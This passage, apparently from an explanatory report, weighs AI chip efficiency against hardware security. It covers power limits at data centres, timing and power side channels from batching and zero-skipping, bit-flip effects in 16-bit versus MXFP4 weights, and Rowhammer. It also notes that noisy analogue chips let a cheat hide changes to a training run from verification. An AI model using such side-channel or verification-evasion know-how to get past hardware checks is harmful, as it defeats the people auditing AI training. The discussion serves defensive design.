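The projection is evidence against the idea that efficient chips will soon end the shortage, but it doesn't prove that efficiency caused the growth. Better models would have attracted users even if the cost per answer had stayed the same, and nobody can observe how much electricity AI would use without the efficiency gains.

Efficiency can still increase supply where electricity is the main limit. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that 93 large AI sites have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, and argues that power grids are now a tighter bottleneck than chips. At a site with a fixed 100-megawatt connection, chips that do 40% more work per watt provide 40% more compute. Whether smaller users benefit depends on who controls the site. If one developer has reserved all of it, that developer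 gets the extra compute.

### Where efficiency and security conflict

Batching and reusing cached results save energy, but they put different users' work on the same hardware, which makes timing leaks possible. Defences such as encryption and error correction use up some of the savings.

Skipping zeros can also leak information. If a chip finishes sooner when the data contain more zeros, its timing and power use reveal something about those data. Nvidia's two-in-four pattern is safer in this respect because the chip always skips the same number of weights.

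Noisy analogue chips would make it harder to verify a training run by repeating a sample of its calculations. Because these chips give slightly different answers each time, the inspector would have to accept small differences, and a cheat could hide changes within that margin.

Keeping data close to the logic die usually saves energy and improves security. HBM uses less energy per bit than ordinary memory because its wires are short, and an attacker can't easily tap those wires without opening the package. Weights stored in on-chip SRAM don't have to cross an external memory bus. SRAM also doesn't store data as charge that leaks and needs refreshing, so Rowhammer doesn't affect it.

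Low-precision formats can limit the damage from a flipped bit. In a 16-bit floating-point weight, flipping one of the 16 bits can multiply the value by 65,536. In MXFP4, an industry-standard 4-bit format, a flip within a single weight can't push it beyond the largest value its group allows. The main danger is a flip in the scale that each group of 32 weights shares. Flipping the scale's highest bit can make all 32 weights enormous, but that is only one of the group's 136 bits. A designer could give the scales extra protection with little overhead, because they take up less than 6% of the storage.

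Weights built permanently into a chip would be even harder to corrupt, and no attacker could replace them with a software update. The owner couldn't update them either, so a hospital that found a dangerous mistake in its model would have to replace the chip.
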